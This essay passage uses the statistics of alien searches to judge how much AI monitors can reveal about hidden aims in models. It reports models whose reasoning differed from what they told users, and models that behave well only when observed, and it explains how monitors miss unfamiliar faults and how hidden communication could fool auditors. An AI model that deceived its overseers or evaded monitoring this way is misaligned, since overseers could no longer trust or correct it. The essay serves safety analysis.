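Weaker AI systems can provide such evidence, whereas nobody can study lesser gods. Anthropic's cheating model gave one goal in its chain of thought and another to the user. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports that models often conclude in their written reasoning that they should refuse an unsafe request and then comply anyway. Neither case shows that a much more capable AI would conceal a plan, but both show that a system's words and actions can be inconsistent. Hume's sunrise also differs from the AI case, because no known process would make the sun rise only until people relied on it. Training could have a similar effect on an AI, since rewarding behaviour that looks good to developers can produce a system that behaves well only when they are looking.

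The worry can also be tested, at least when it concerns a series of systems. Unless AIs become good at deceiving people all at once, some should try it and do it badly. Suppose a pessimist expects each new generation of models to have a 30 per cent chance of producing a visible attempt. The chance of seeing none in ten generations would then be only about 3 per cent, so if that happened, the pessimist should become less worried. Developers can also compare how models behave when they seem to be under observation and when they don't. If careful comparisons repeatedly showed no difference, that would also count against the worry.

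None of this rules out the possibility that the first AI to try to deceive anyone is already perfect at it. No test result could be evidence for or against this possibility, so how seriously to take it depends on whether there are independent reasons to expect such a sudden jump in ability.

### Three problems in looking for aliens

Scientists who search for life beyond the earth also have to interpret finding nothing. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, identify three problems:

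- **Unbounded explanatory capacity:** sufficiently advanced aliens could explain any observation, even a door that swings at night.
- **Unbounded avoidance capacity:** aliens could also explain finding nothing, because they might be hiding or living somewhere the search didn't reach, such as deep under the surface of Mars.
- **Incomplete natural understanding:** an observation that no known natural process explains might come from an unknown one.

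They then calculate how much a search can teach. Let TPP be the probability that the search detects aliens at a place where they exist. Kipping and Wright compare the hypothesis that no place has aliens with the hypothesis that some fraction do, treating every fraction as equally likely. Finding nothing at one place multiplies the odds in favour of aliens by

K = 1 − TPP/2.

A perfect search has a TPP of 1, so finding nothing halves the odds. Nine perfect searches that find nothing reduce the odds to a tenth, which Kipping and Wright count as strong evidence. A search with a TPP of 0, which they call "impotent", gives a K of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The monitor in the invented example is just as uninformative about unfamiliar dangers.

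Nobody knows the true positive probability (TPP) for aliens in general. Kipping and Wright say that one can't legitimately set it even at 0.01, because it depends on how elusive the aliens are. A detection rate for unfamiliar AI dangers is equally hard to justify, whether it is 5 per cent or 50.

Scientists can say more once they specify what they are looking for. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that if scientists observed about 40 planets perfectly and found none with a chosen feature, they could be 99.9 per cent sure that at most 20 per cent of such planets have it. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent takes about 80 planets. The planets also have to be of the right type. If each one has a 50 per cent chance of being the right type, the paper's method counts 80 observations as 40.

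What a search shows when it finds nothing also depends on how much of the search space it covers. *Searching for Technosignatures* (2019) explains that scientists need a statistical model of the signals they might receive before they can interpret a failure to find any. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) considers a survey out to 100 light years, which would cover only about three ten-millionths of the search space. Finding nothing there would reveal little, however good the telescopes were.

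Eighty tests that find no fault in one AI model are weaker evidence than observations of 80 planets. All the tests examine the same network, so if one misses a fault, the others may miss it for the same reason. They also cover very few of the situations in which the model will be used.

### What changes when the system can be copied, rerun and opened

The possibility that something could evade detection without limit is much less of a problem in monitoring AI than in searching for alien civilisations. Developers can copy a model, train a fault into the copy and measure how often the monitor detects it, whereas astronomers can't put a civilisation on a known planet to test their telescope. Developers can also return a copy to the same starting point, run it in thousands of slightly different situations and record its activations each time. These tests let them measure a limit on how well a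 given fault can escape detection. The problem remains for faults that nobody knows how to create.

It may also be harder to rerun systems that learn from long histories of interaction. In the University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a doctoral student describes communication in which each message changes the rules for interpreting the next. Such a conversation could make sense to the participants but look like noise to everyone else. An auditor who copied only the latest messages could misread them. The student says this is not evidence that present AI systems communicate this way, and notes that AI agents in simulations tend to settle on stable conventions.

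People can explain any log, even a perfectly clean one, as the work of a clever enough AI, but only if they leave that AI's abilities vague. Developers can test what a particular system can do, which they can't do with aliens. If a copy of the system can't carry out a certain plan even with extra training and tools, and isn't underperforming on purpose, that plan probably doesn't explain the log.

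Almost all of the problem of incomplete understanding in the search for aliens also applies to monitoring AI. It mostly affects what people can conclude from an alarm. Kipping and Wright show that, to claim odds of more than 10 to 1 in favour of aliens, scientists must put the probability that an undiscovered natural process explains the observation below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This holds even if they are certain that no known process can explain it. A researcher who finds an unexplained pattern in a model's activations faces the same limit before calling it a hidden aim with that much confidence. Unlike an astronomer, the researcher can alter the pattern and run the model again, which may rule out some harmless explanations. Developers can also pause a system at much lower odds than scientists would need before announcing that they had found aliens.

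Incomplete understanding also makes a monitor's false-alarm rate harder to measure, which affects what developers can conclude when it flags nothing. Kipping and Wright point out that measuring how often people mistakenly report alien spacecraft would require a place known to have none. If aliens visited everywhere, no such place would exist. Similarly, if ordinary training often produced a hidden aim, many of the models that developers used as harmless examples might have it. Developers would then record some correct alarms as false ones, and might raise the threshold until the monitor stopped flagging the aim. They could instead use models too weak to carry out any hidden plan, but the false-alarm rate may differ on stronger models.
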